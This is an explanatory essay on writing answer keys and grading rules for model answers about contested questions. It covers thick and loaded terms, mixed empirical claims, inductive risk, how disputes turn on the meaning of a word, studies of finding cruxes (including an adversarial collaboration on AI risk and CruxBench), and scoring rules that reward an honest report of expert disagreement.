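Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept that nobody can tell what falls under "just" or "courageous" without making evaluations, but they deny that this makes the words impossible to analyse. McDowell's argument works against analyses in which description alone settles every case, and they offer two patterns of analysis in which description alone does not settle every case.

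In their first pattern the description gives only a general type of property, and evaluation selects within the type:

x is T = x is good (or bad), x has some properties of general type A, and those properties make anything that has them good (or bad)

One sense of "selfish" concerns a type of act, bringing about one's own happiness rather than other people's, and not the motive behind it. A strict impartialist thinks it is selfish to take 10 units of happiness for oneself when someone else could have had 11. Someone who thinks everyone may favour themselves to some extent will disagree about that case, but will agree that taking 10 when others could have had 1,000 is selfish. The two share a concept but differ over which acts of that type are wrong.

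The second pattern puts a further evaluation inside the description. On this analysis, a courageous act is one in which the agent accepts harm or the risk of harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it, and which is good for that reason. Identifying such acts requires a view about which goals are good. "Cruel" could work similarly. If a cruel policy is one that causes suffering out of proportion to any good it achieves, and is wrong for that reason, then the amount of suffering is an empirical matter, but whether it is out of proportion is a value judgment. This would also explain why Putnam's surgeon isn't cruel.

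Simon Blackburn defends separating description from evaluation because he thinks moral criticism needs it. When people call an adult woman "cute", he argues, they respond with admiration or envy to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. A critic who wants to say that this appearance deserves no such response must be able to describe it without admiring it. He also points out that the evaluation a word expresses can change from positive to negative. "Frugal" is usually praise, but not for someone whose job is to entertain guests. In some places he treats such words as merely loaded, with an attitude that listeners infer from what the speaker says. His opponents can reply to the point about criticism that they too can name the general kind of appearance at issue and deny that it merits admiration.

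Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia's survey, argues that the evaluation comes from how people use thick words, not from what the words mean. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" If the first sentence simply asserted that her restraint was good, they should be willing to deny it or ask about it. Väyrynen concludes that the praise is a background assumption that speakers take for granted while talking about something else. Speakers can also suspend it, for instance by calling Isolde chaste while leaving open whether that is good.

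Defenders of the view that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning point out that "It was cruel, and not bad in any way for being cruel" sounds like a contradiction. They can also explain the reluctance about Isolde differently, since someone who thinks that nothing deserves the word "chaste" won't suggest that she might. The debate is open, but whichever side is right, Väyrynen's examples show that turning a loaded claim into a question doesn't make it neutral. An answer that asks "Would the site enable drug use?" still conveys disapproval through the word "enable".

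Adding a disclaimer may not work well either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter (2020) found evidence that speakers can cancel the evaluation more easily in positive thick terms than in negative ones. If so, adding "I mean 'cruel' neutrally" works poorly, and replacing the word is better.

### Marking "this policy is cruel"

The positions lead to different marks for the claim about housing benefit.

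| Position | What it implies for "this policy is cruel" | What the grader should accept |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell and Putnam | It describes and condemns at once, and no neutral phrase covers the same cases | An answer that names facts bearing on the claim without pretending that they replace the word |
| Elstein and Hurka | It has an empirical part (what hardship the policy causes) and a value part (which hardship is wrong) | An answer that states both parts |
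| Blackburn | It pairs a description with an attitude, and a person could accept one and reject the other | An answer that states both parts and allows for someone who admits the hardship but doesn't condemn it |
| Väyrynen | The literal claim may be descriptive, and the condemnation stays in the background | "Empirical" for the literal claim, provided that the answer also brings out the condemnation |

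None of these positions supports an answer that only labels the sentence "fact" or "value". An answer is acceptable under all of them if it says what evidence could show about the policy and what people could still dispute afterwards, so the grader doesn't need to know which position is true. The answer key should therefore not record "cruel" under a single label.

Väyrynen's view seems to support the label "empirical" most, but even he accepts that a word's meaning can contain an evaluation of the kind in Elstein and Hurka's second pattern. If "cruel" means "causing more suffering than the aim justifies", the council's defenders and critics could agree on how many tenants lose their homes and still disagree about whether the sentence is true.

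### Empirical claims that need a value judgment first

Researchers often test claims that contain a value-laden word. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls these *mixed claims*. They state a causal or statistical relation, but defining at least one of the variables requires a value judgment. "Unemployment lowers well-being" is a mixed claim. To test it, a researcher has to decide what well-being is, and this depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it.

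How a researcher defines well-being can change the result. On one view, people are doing well if they are satisfied with their lives, so the researcher asks them to rate their satisfaction. On another, they are doing well if their days are pleasant, so the researcher records their moods. On a third, they are doing well if they have what they need, such as health, company and something worthwhile to do. Someone who loses a job might become less satisfied with life but have more pleasant days. Losing the job would then lower their well-being on the first view and raise it on the second.

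Once a researcher defines "well-being", the claim that unemployment lowers well-being is as testable as any other. An answer that treats it only as a value claim, because well-being is a value-laden idea, ignores evidence that matters to the dispute. Calling the claim purely empirical hides the choice of measure. A good answer would say, for instance, that surveys can show whether unemployed people are less satisfied with life, and that people may disagree about whether satisfaction is the right thing to measure.

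Alexandrova accepts that scientists will make mixed claims, but she wants them to state the value judgments openly, check whether the finding depends on a controversial one, and consult the people concerned. The same check also helps whoever writes an answer key. If unemployment makes people worse off on every measure that the parties take seriously, their disagreement about what well-being is isn't a crux, and an answer can say plainly that unemployment lowers well-being.

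### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect whether someone accepts a claim after everyone has agreed on its terms. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

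The point can take the form of a calculation. Suppose an official must decide whether to close a consumption site because it may have increased assaults nearby. Let p be the probability that it did, F the cost of closing a site that did no such harm, and M the cost of keeping one that did. Closing the site has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives

close if p > F / (F + M)

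Suppose two officials agree that p, the probability that a site is harmful, is 0.7. One thinks that closing a harmless site would be four times as bad as keeping a harmful one open, so her threshold for closing it is 4/5, or 0.8, and she keeps it open. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so his threshold is 0.5 and he closes it. If she says "the evidence isn't strong enough" and he says "the evidence is clear", they seem to disagree about the evidence. An answer that tells them to re-examine the studies misdiagnoses their disagreement, because they already agree about the probability.

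Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted that 0.7 is the right figure. Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in 2000 by showing that such judgments occur throughout a study, not only at the end. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as tumours is more likely to make dioxin look dangerous than one who doesn't.

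For answers to contested questions, Jeffrey's advice is still a sensible default. A model can report how strong the evidence is, then say separately that people may want more or less certainty before acting. Douglas's argument limits this advice, since the strength of the evidence may depend on how researchers classified doubtful cases. An answer needs to mention this only where the classification could change the result, for example if the rise in disorder near a site disappears once analysts leave out calls that the police couldn't classify.

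### Disputes over how to use a word

The test for merely verbal disputes, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains, can mislead when the word also expresses an evaluation. Two sports fans might agree about every race that the horse Secretariat ran, how fast he was and how he trained. One says that he was a great athlete, and the other says that a horse can't be an athlete. Without the word "athlete", they have nothing left to dispute about the horse, but they may still disagree about which creatures deserve the kind of admiration that goes with being called one.

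David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this *metalinguistic negotiation*. Each speaker uses the word in the sense they think people should adopt. They disagree about how to use the word, given what depends on it, but they don't need to mention definitions and may not notice that they are arguing about one. If a law gives extra police patrols to "unsafe" neighbourhoods, an argument over whether a street is unsafe can be an argument over who should get the patrols. The answer key should record this as a definitional disagreement that hides a value disagreement, and state what depends on the word.

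W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as democracy and social justice, are *essentially contested*, meaning that disputes about their proper use are bound to continue. People use these concepts to praise things that have several parts, and they disagree about which parts matter most. One person judges a democracy mainly by whether citizens can remove a government, another by how equally they take part in decisions. Each knows that others dispute their use of the concept and defends it against them. An answer that uses only one definition of democracy to classify a country therefore takes a side in this dispute while appearing only to report a fact.

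Gallie's label is easy to overuse. A word that people argue over in politics may have a settled meaning in a particular context, as "safe" does in a regulation that sets a limit on lead in drinking water. The answer should then use the regulation's meaning, though it can add that people may dispute the limit.

Elstein and Hurka's discussion of justice shows why an answer can't stop at "it depends what you mean". Suppose one person says that just distributions are equal and another says that they reward merit. They disagree about which distributions are good. If an answer gives each of them a separate definition of "just", both claims become true and the disagreement seems to disappear, even though the two definitions restate it.

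### When a loaded word passes for a neutral one

Some words, unlike "cruel", carry an evaluation that most readers don't notice. Bell (2024), in *‘Just The Facts’*, introduced the term *descriptive masquerade* for thick concepts that seem only to describe. The main example is "obesity". The World Health Organization defines it as a body mass index of 30 or more, which sounds like a measurement, but the word has long suggested personal failure. Bell cites research in which obesity specialists associated obesity with laziness and stupidity, and argues that such associations lead doctors to assume without evidence that a patient eats badly or doesn't exercise. Because the word refers to something real, people can defend it as "just science", which protects the evaluation from criticism.

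*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It warns that a model can pick one of a term's several legitimate meanings and present the result as if that meaning were the only one. For example, a hiring manager might ask which applicant is the most qualified, where "qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or how well someone works in a team. The model may name a candidate based on whichever measure is salient to it, and the manager then believes that the choice was objective.

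An American insurance case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". A judge used a language model to test the word's ordinary meaning. The judge's prompt produced an unqualified answer that the installation can count as landscaping, but other prompts produced the opposite answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "masquerade" more broadly than Bell does. Bell is concerned with evaluations that don't fit the facts and often harm people who already lack power. Nobody has to be a victim of prejudice in the trampoline case, where the only fault is that a choice among meanings looks like a finding. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often models do this.

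The grader can make the same mistake when it applies a rubric. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a rubric OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions understand differently, so a model that applies the rubric has to choose an interpretation. Defining a term such as "harmful" helps, but some cases will still be borderline. A criterion that just asks whether the answer "handles loaded language fairly" would leave the grader to decide which language is loaded and what counts as fair.

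### A rule for grading loaded terms

A more workable criterion has two parts that a grader can check. When a disputed claim depends on a thick or contested term, the answer should say which meanings of the term would make evidence relevant to the claim, and what would still be in dispute under each of those meanings.

The rule doesn't require a neutral synonym, so it is compatible with McDowell's view that there may not be one. For "this policy is cruel", an answer could consider two things the critic might mean, neither of which has to be the whole meaning of "cruel". If the critic means that the policy causes severe hardship, records of evictions and debt are relevant evidence, but people could still disagree about whether the hardship is justified. If the critic means that officials intended to hurt claimants, internal documents are relevant evidence, but the officials' motives might not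 settle whether the city should keep the policy.

The table lists four things a speaker might mean by the claim "the site makes the neighbourhood less safe". The results are invented, on the assumption that similar areas without a site saw no change over the same period.

| What "less safe" could mean | Relevant evidence | Invented result, before and after | What stays in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
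| Strangers attack or rob more people | Police records, surveys of victims | 40 a year, then 40 | Whether safety is only a matter of crime |
| More discarded needles put people at risk of injury | Street counts | 60 a week, then 25 | How much a small risk to children should count against the site |
| More residents are afraid to walk at night | Surveys of residents | 30%, then 42% | Whether the city should act on fear when crime hasn't risen |
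| More people die there, including from overdoses | Death records | 12 a year, then 8 | Whether the safety of people who use drugs is part of the neighbourhood's safety |

According to these figures, the neighbourhood is less safe measured by fear, safer measured by needles and deaths, and unchanged measured by assaults and robberies. A resident and a nurse could accept every figure and still give opposite answers to the question as asked, because they disagree about which of these changes should decide it, and for whom.

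An answer that met the rule might read: "Crime records and needle counts can show whether physical risks near the site have changed, and a survey can show whether residents feel less safe. These results may conflict. Even with all of them, people can disagree about how much fear should count when the risk of assault hasn't risen, and about whether preventing overdoses among the site's clients makes the neighbourhood safer."

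Three shorter answers would fail. "Police figures show no increase in crime, so the claim is false" treats one meaning as the only one. "Safety is subjective" leaves out four measurable questions. "It depends how you define safety" is true, but it doesn't provide a definition that evidence could bear on or identify what the parties would still dispute.

The rule also needs limits, or it will reward pedantry. An answer shouldn't have to unpack a word that the parties use in the same way, or one whose different meanings all lead to the same conclusion. If assaults, needles, fear and deaths had all increased, the claim would hold under all four meanings, and the answer should say that the site made the neighbourhood less safe. The key should list the meanings that people in the dispute actually use, so that the grader doesn't reward an answer for inventing another.

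### Is the criterion neutral?

One could object that separating facts from values is itself a controversial philosophical position. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so they count the wrongness of slavery as a fact. Some religious traditions don't separate what a thing is from what is good for it, and they treat what God forbids as a matter of truth rather than anyone's attitude. A model trained to sort every dispute into facts and values may promote a view of morality that many of its users reject.

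Part of the objection depends on how the answer words the distinction. The criterion doesn't require values to be matters of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a gap between evaluative and non-evaluative claims could exist even if values were a special kind of fact. A realist can use the test for a value disagreement, as long as the test supposes agreement on all the *non-moral* facts, and still say that one of the parties is mistaken.

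Some wordings do take a side, such as "The rest is just your personal preference," which implies that nobody can be right about it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes AI systems that represent what people care about only as a preference ranking. One community member may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want to limit harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. A ranking records which option each person prefers but omits their reasons, so a moral disagreement looks like a difference in taste. To avoid the same mistake, an answer should say that evidence about the effects won't settle the remaining question by itself, and give the reasons on each side.

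Putnam's position supports a modest version of the criterion. He attacked a *dichotomy*, the idea that every judgment falls on one side of a sharp line and only factual judgments are open to reason. He didn't deny that people can usefully *distinguish* ethical judgments from others for particular purposes. A model can separate "how many tenants were evicted?" from "was that justified?" without a theory that classifies every sentence containing "cruel". If a claim is hard to classify, the answer key can accept more than one label.

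In a dispute about euthanasia, a believer may say that a human life belongs to God, and mean this as a truth about the world. Studies couldn't settle the claim, so it isn't empirical in the usual sense, but filing it under values suggests that it reports what the believer cares about. An answer key that has only empirical, value and definitional entries will misclassify it. The key writer can record it separately, as a factual disagreement that evidence is unlikely to resolve, and note the moral conclusions that depend on it.

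Requiring testable meanings can also favour outsiders. Suppose a community says that a mine would desecrate a sacred mountain. An answer could interpret "desecrate" as damage to the site or distress among worshippers, both of which researchers can measure. Members of the community might reply that they mean neither, and that the mine would desecrate the mountain even if nobody were distressed. McDowell's argument predicts this sort of failure. The rule allows an answer to say that no measurable meaning captures the claim, but a grader looking for evidence and measurements may prefer an answer that replaces the community's claim with a measurable one.

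A grader can apply even a harmless distinction unequally. For example, a grader might expect an answer to explain the value judgment in "cruel" but not the one in "efficient", although whether a benefits system is efficient also depends on which costs count and whose. Critics of the system would then have to explain their terms, while its defenders would not. People who write answer keys can reduce this bias by checking both sides' vocabulary for loaded terms, though they will find it hardest to notice the ones they use themselves.

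## When experts, parties and models disagree about the crux

Experts can accept every entry in an answer key and still disagree about which entry keeps the dispute going. Suppose five experts review the key for the supervised drug consumption site. They all agree that the site's effect on nearby crime is an empirical question, and that whether a city should provide a place for illegal drug use is a question of values. But when the key writer asks which of the two keeps supporters and opponents apart, three pick crime and two pick the city's role.

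### Why people can agree on the parts but not the crux

Experts sometimes name different cruxes because they are thinking of different people. An expert thinking mostly about the site's supporters will name overdose deaths, while one thinking mostly about worried neighbours will name disorder, and each is right about that group.

A person can also have two reasons that are each enough to support their position. Suppose Carla opposes the site because she expects it to increase disorder, and also because she thinks a city shouldn't provide a place for illegal drug use. If the council persuaded her on only one of these points, she would still oppose the site because of the other. Neither point is a crux on its own, but she would drop her opposition if she gave up both. A key writer who tests one entry at a time would wrongly conclude that nothing could change her mind. Testing entries in combination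 avoids this error, and the writer can then record the two as a joint crux.

Dev's case is the reverse. He supports the site only if it prevents deaths and doesn't add to disorder, so each condition is a crux by itself, because learning that either one fails would change his mind. An expert who has just heard him worry about disorder may call that *the* crux and overlook the question of deaths.

People also give factual reasons for positions they hold on other grounds. Someone who objects to the site on principle may talk about crime at a public meeting because a crime forecast is more likely to sway the council. An expert who takes the speech at face value will call the dispute empirical, while one who has noticed that the speaker switches to a new forecast whenever the old one fails will say it is about values.

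### Do factual beliefs follow group values?

The speaker at the meeting may be sincere. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that people tend to accept the factual claims that keep them in good standing with groups whose values they share, and called this *identity-protective cognition*. If he is right, a disagreement about values can produce a real disagreement about facts.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues had about 1,100 American adults interpret a small table of results. The same numbers showed some participants whether a skin cream helped a rash, and others whether crime fell in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Participants who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table. They did better on the handgun table mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals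 and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate did.

Later work weakens this result. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that such designs can't easily separate loyalty to a group from prior belief. Someone who has read a lot of evidence that handgun bans work has a reason to distrust a table that suggests otherwise, regardless of what their group believes. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. That counts against the most striking part of Kahan's finding, that skill with numbers makes the bias worse.

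People can also change beliefs that they seem to want to hold. Psychologists have often attributed belief in conspiracy theories to motivated reasoning, but in recent experiments a personalised, evidence-based conversation with an AI substantially and durably reduced such beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that this works even when people think the AI is human. Conspiracy beliefs differ from positions on drug policy, but the result is a reason not to assume that evidence can't change someone's mind just because their group has a stake in the answer.

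Someone writing an answer key can leave much of this debate open, because the cause of a belief doesn't determine whether it is empirical or a value. In the dispute over the speed limit, Ben's forecast that most drivers will ignore the new signs is empirical even if he believes it only because his friends do. His motive does matter to whether the forecast is a crux, since it isn't one for him if he would oppose the limit however many drivers complied. The best way to find out is to ask him what he would conclude if most drivers complied, though his reply is only a prediction about himself.

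An answer that calls opponents' worries about crime a cover for moral disapproval makes an empirical claim about their psychology. It should earn no points for that claim unless the key contains evidence for it.

### How often people agree on the type of a claim

Experts can also split because they type the claims differently. Researchers who ask people to label claims usually report a statistic that corrects for lucky agreement. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

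κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha (α) has the same two reference points and can be used with more annotators.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, classified the core claims of posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to change their opinions, as claims of fact, value or policy. Two members of the research team independently labelled 100 posts, and their kappa was only 0.450. Across the whole corpus, 44.7% of posts were about value, 28.0% about fact and 27.3% about policy. If both annotators used the labels in roughly those proportions, they would agree on about 35% of posts by chance, and a kappa of 0.450 would mean that they actually agreed on about 64%.

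GPT-5.1, which labelled the corpus, had a kappa of 0.454 with one annotator and 0.683 with the other. Its kappa with a second model, GLM-5.2, was higher, at 0.751, but agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right.

Chen and colleagues don't report which types the annotators confused, but Park and Cardie do for an older dataset from 2018. *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments* describes 731 public comments on American rules about debt collection, which annotators divided into 4,931 sentences and clauses. Two annotators independently marked each unit as fact, testimony (a fact about the writer's own experience), value, policy or a reference to a source, and alpha was 0.648.

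Most of the disagreements were between value and testimony or between value and fact. The annotators confused value with testimony when a commenter's story spanned several units and included opinions about the events. They confused value with fact when a single unit contained both, as in "Unfortunate, but yes they are allowed to deny due process", and they had to guess whether the commenter mainly wanted to express a feeling or state a fact. Park and Cardie note that smaller units would avoid the problem, but text is harder for software to divide that finely. Someone writing a key by hand can enter "they are allowed to deny due process" and "this is unfortunate" as separate claims.

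Neither set of labels can be used as an answer key without changes. Park and Cardie treat predictions as unverifiable, so they wouldn't count "fewer people will get hurt" as a fact, although it is an empirical claim in the sense that matters here. Chen and colleagues label "Marijuana should be legalized" as policy whether the writer's reason is the cost of prisons or personal freedom, so the label shows what the writer wants done but not the crux.

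Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise unstated. Under the same guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, mainly because different annotators worked on them, not because the topics differed. One group of three annotators reached 0.753, but alpha was 0.367 when all five labelled the same 186 items. A key writer could therefore get a high alpha by choosing reviewers who think alike. Reviewers who sympathise with different sides will probably agree less often, but they are more likely to notice a premise that one side takes for granted.

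### What happened when opponents looked for their cruxes together

Opponents may have trouble finding what divides them, even with plenty of time. In 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran an eight-week *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views investigate their disagreement together. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in 2025, but the figures here come from an earlier summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

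Eleven participants were sceptical of the risk and eleven were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The participants looked for cruxes that could be settled soon, mostly by 2030. Cruxes were the questions whose answers would change their beliefs about catastrophe the most.

To compare the candidates, the researchers used each question's *value of information*. Let p be a person's current probability of catastrophe and q the probability they give to the answer "yes". Let p₁ and p₀ be what they would believe about catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". In the version that Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use for a similar purpose, the value is

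VOI = H(p) − [qH(p₁) + (1 − q)H(p₀)]

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty in bits. H is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 50% confident in a claim and thinks a question is equally likely to be answered "yes", which would move them to 70%, or "no", which would move them to 30%. That question is worth about 0.12 bits. A "yes" to another question would move them to 99%, but they give it only a 1% chance. That question is worth about 0.009 bits because a "yes" is so unlikely. A key writer who asks only "what would change your mind?" may collect cruxes like the second.

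The answer to a question can also move both sides without bringing them closer on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a concerned person is at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, and both think "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The concerned person would go to 30% or 10%, and the sceptic to 1.5% or 0.5%. The gap would be either 28.5 or 9.5 percentage points, which averages 19, the same as now. An answer can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides give it different probabilities.

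The researchers therefore also estimated how much of the gap each question would close. One of the best questions would close about 5% of it, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Discussion didn't narrow the gap much either. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

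Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the dispute, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Research that resolved one group's doubts would often not have persuaded the other. An answer that named a single crux would therefore describe only one side of the dispute.

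The participants disagreed about the probability of an event, and more than a month of work barely reduced the disagreement. The researchers traced much of the gap to long-range expectations, such as how soon AI will far surpass people and how difficult it would be to kill everyone. They also found different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group reasoned from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct. These are beliefs about how the world works, even if nobody can test them by 2030, so a grader can't conclude that values must be responsible just because the disagreement persisted.

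The project was small, and the concerned participants came through the funder's staff and the effective altruism community, so other opponents might converge more. Similar projects in science have had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when participants were asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% described some change and 24% described none. The other 41% or so gave complicated answers, such as that they had learned when each theory holds.

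Track records so far give a key writer little reason to favor either superforecasters or domain experts when the two groups disagree about AI risk. In an earlier tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants, 38 short-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall.

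### Can a model name the crux in advance?

A model that explains a dispute usually has to name the crux without watching the parties argue. Two studies from 2026 suggest that models aren't yet good at this, at least in forecasting.

For CruxBench, Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. For each question, they gave eight models up to ten news articles and asked each model for one yes-or-no question that would resolve within a particular 30-day window and change beliefs about the Polymarket question. A separate model then identified the day the answer became known, and the score depended on how far the market price moved between the day before and the day after.

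| | Average score (bits) | Equivalent move for a market at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.016 | To about 57% |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 | To about 55% |
| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | To about 71% |

The last column is an illustration, since the real markets started from many different prices. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing, and the researchers didn't correct those tests for multiple comparisons. The gap between the best model and hindsight overstates what the models missed, because some of the largest price movements came from noise or from events nobody could have foreseen. The method also requires models whose training ended before the events, so it leaves out the newest ones.

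Wording had a large effect on the scores. One market was on whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the market moved by 0.135 bits around the arrests. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether the police would arrest *and charge* a suspect. It scored 0.002, because the charges came four days later, when most traders had already reacted. An answer key entry such as "the crux is the effect on crime" may therefore be too loose to grade against. The entry should specify which crime, where and over what period.

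Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will disagree about. They had models forecast 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, nine times each, and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, about thirty times each. They then prompted a model to compare the forecasts in pairs and extract the cruxes, meaning the factual questions on which the two forecasts took different sides. Separately, they asked a model to name the cruxes in advance.

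The researchers pooled up to 25 "in advance" cruxes and up to 25 "afterwards" cruxes for each game or event, then grouped those that meant the same thing. They counted the groups that contained both kinds. For comparison, they shuffled the two labels among the cruxes while keeping the groups the same.

| | Groups with both kinds | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
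| Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |

Scores below the shuffled baseline show that the cruxes the model listed in advance and the ones its forecasts disagreed about were mostly about different things. They don't show that the model would have done better by guessing. Suppose a model lists two cruxes in advance, both about free throws, and its forecasts disagree about two others, both about turnovers. The four cruxes form two groups, and neither group contains cruxes from both lists. Shuffled labels would mix the groups two times out of three, so the baseline is 67% and the score is 0%. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model listed in advance the question of whether free throws would be decisive. Its forecasts disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

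In the Metaculus test, the model that named cruxes in advance was given only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches, so some of its misses were unavoidable. But the basketball model was given the same scouting reports used for the forecasts and still scored below the baseline in 55 of 59 games. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Giving the model one finished forecast helped much more, raising the overlap to 18.8% in basketball, against a baseline of 25.1%, and to about the baseline on Metaculus.

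Reber and colleagues weighted every crux equally, so missing a trivial one counted as much as missing an important one. They also used one model to decide which cruxes matched, and tuned it to agree with another model's judgments rather than people's. Redrawing the cruxes named in advance changed the Metaculus gap by about ten percentage points. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

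Both studies concern factual cruxes in forecasting, so their results bear only indirectly on disputes whose crux might be a principle. They do suggest that asking a model once for "the crux" when drafting a key is likely to miss a lot. A key writer could instead have a model argue each side many times, compare the arguments in pairs and collect the points on which they differ. The resulting list would still describe the model's arguments, so someone who knows the parties has to check that it matches their cruxes.

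### What to do when the panel splits

If three of five experts say the crux is empirical and two say it is about values, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs of experts agree, three pairs on the empirical side and one on the values side. If the five had flipped coins instead, 5 of the 10 pairs would agree on average.

Before scoring anything, the key writer should ask each expert to explain their answer, because many disagreements between experts come from details the question leaves unclear. Experts who were thinking of different parties may all accept a key entry that says whose crux it is. Two experts who disagree about Ana and Ben may only be imagining different injury figures.

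If the split survives, there are several ways to score an answer that gives one diagnosis. The numbers are illustrative.

| Key | Answer says "empirical" | Answer says "value" | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 0 | Always saying "empirical" |
| Accept either | 1 | 1 | Neither over the other |
| Proportional credit | 0.6 | 0.4 | Always saying "empirical" |

The majority key marks an answer as wrong although two of the five experts would have given it. The key that accepts either answer is fairer and can still catch one that calls the dispute merely verbal, but it doesn't encourage the model to mention that the experts were split.

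Proportional credit looks like a compromise, but it trains the model in the same way as the majority key. If the model says "empirical" with probability x, its expected credit is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

which is highest when x is 1. The smaller difference in credit may not even slow the training down, because GRPO, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues used, measures rewards in standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose two answers say "empirical", two say "value", and all four score the same on everything else. Under the majority key their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under proportional credit they are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Either way, the first two answers receive +1 and the others −1.

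To reward an honest report of the split, the key has to score a stated share. Suppose the answer gives a number r for the share of experts who would call the crux empirical. The grader picks one of the five experts at random, sets y to 1 if that expert said "empirical" and 0 otherwise, and charges the answer the squared error (r − y)². The expected loss is

0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r² = (r − 0.6)² + 0.24

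| Stated share for "empirical" | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.60 |

A 60/40 answer now scores better than a certain one because the grader squares the difference between r and y. If it used the absolute difference instead, the expected loss would be 0.48 for an answer of 60% and 0.40 for an answer of 100%, and the model would learn to sound certain again.

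Under this rule, an answer of 50/50 loses only 0.01 more than the correct share, so the score barely separates a model that can predict the panel's view from one that hedges. The rule also requires a number, which suits a test better than a conversation. The 60% is a share of experts, so it would be a mistake to tell the reader that "this dispute is 60% empirical." In ordinary prose, a good answer might be, "People who study this dispute disagree about what keeps it going. Some think most opponents would accept the site if crime didn't rise. Others think most would still object to the city's involvement."

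Sometimes it is better to drop the item, because a 3–2 vote is a weak basis for calling any answer wrong. If 60% of all qualified experts would say "empirical", a new panel of five would still produce a majority for "value" about 32% of the time. If the true figure were 80%, that would happen about 6% of the time, so a 4–1 vote can support a majority key, provided the key writer has read the dissenter's reasons and they don't reveal a party the others forgot.

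If the panel still splits 3–2 on the crux after discussion and rewording, the key writer should drop that item unless the evaluation can score stated shares. The entries the panel agreed on can stay. An answer about the consumption site can still earn points for treating the effect on crime as empirical and the city's role as a question of values, whichever the experts think matters more.

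## Writing the criterion and assigning points

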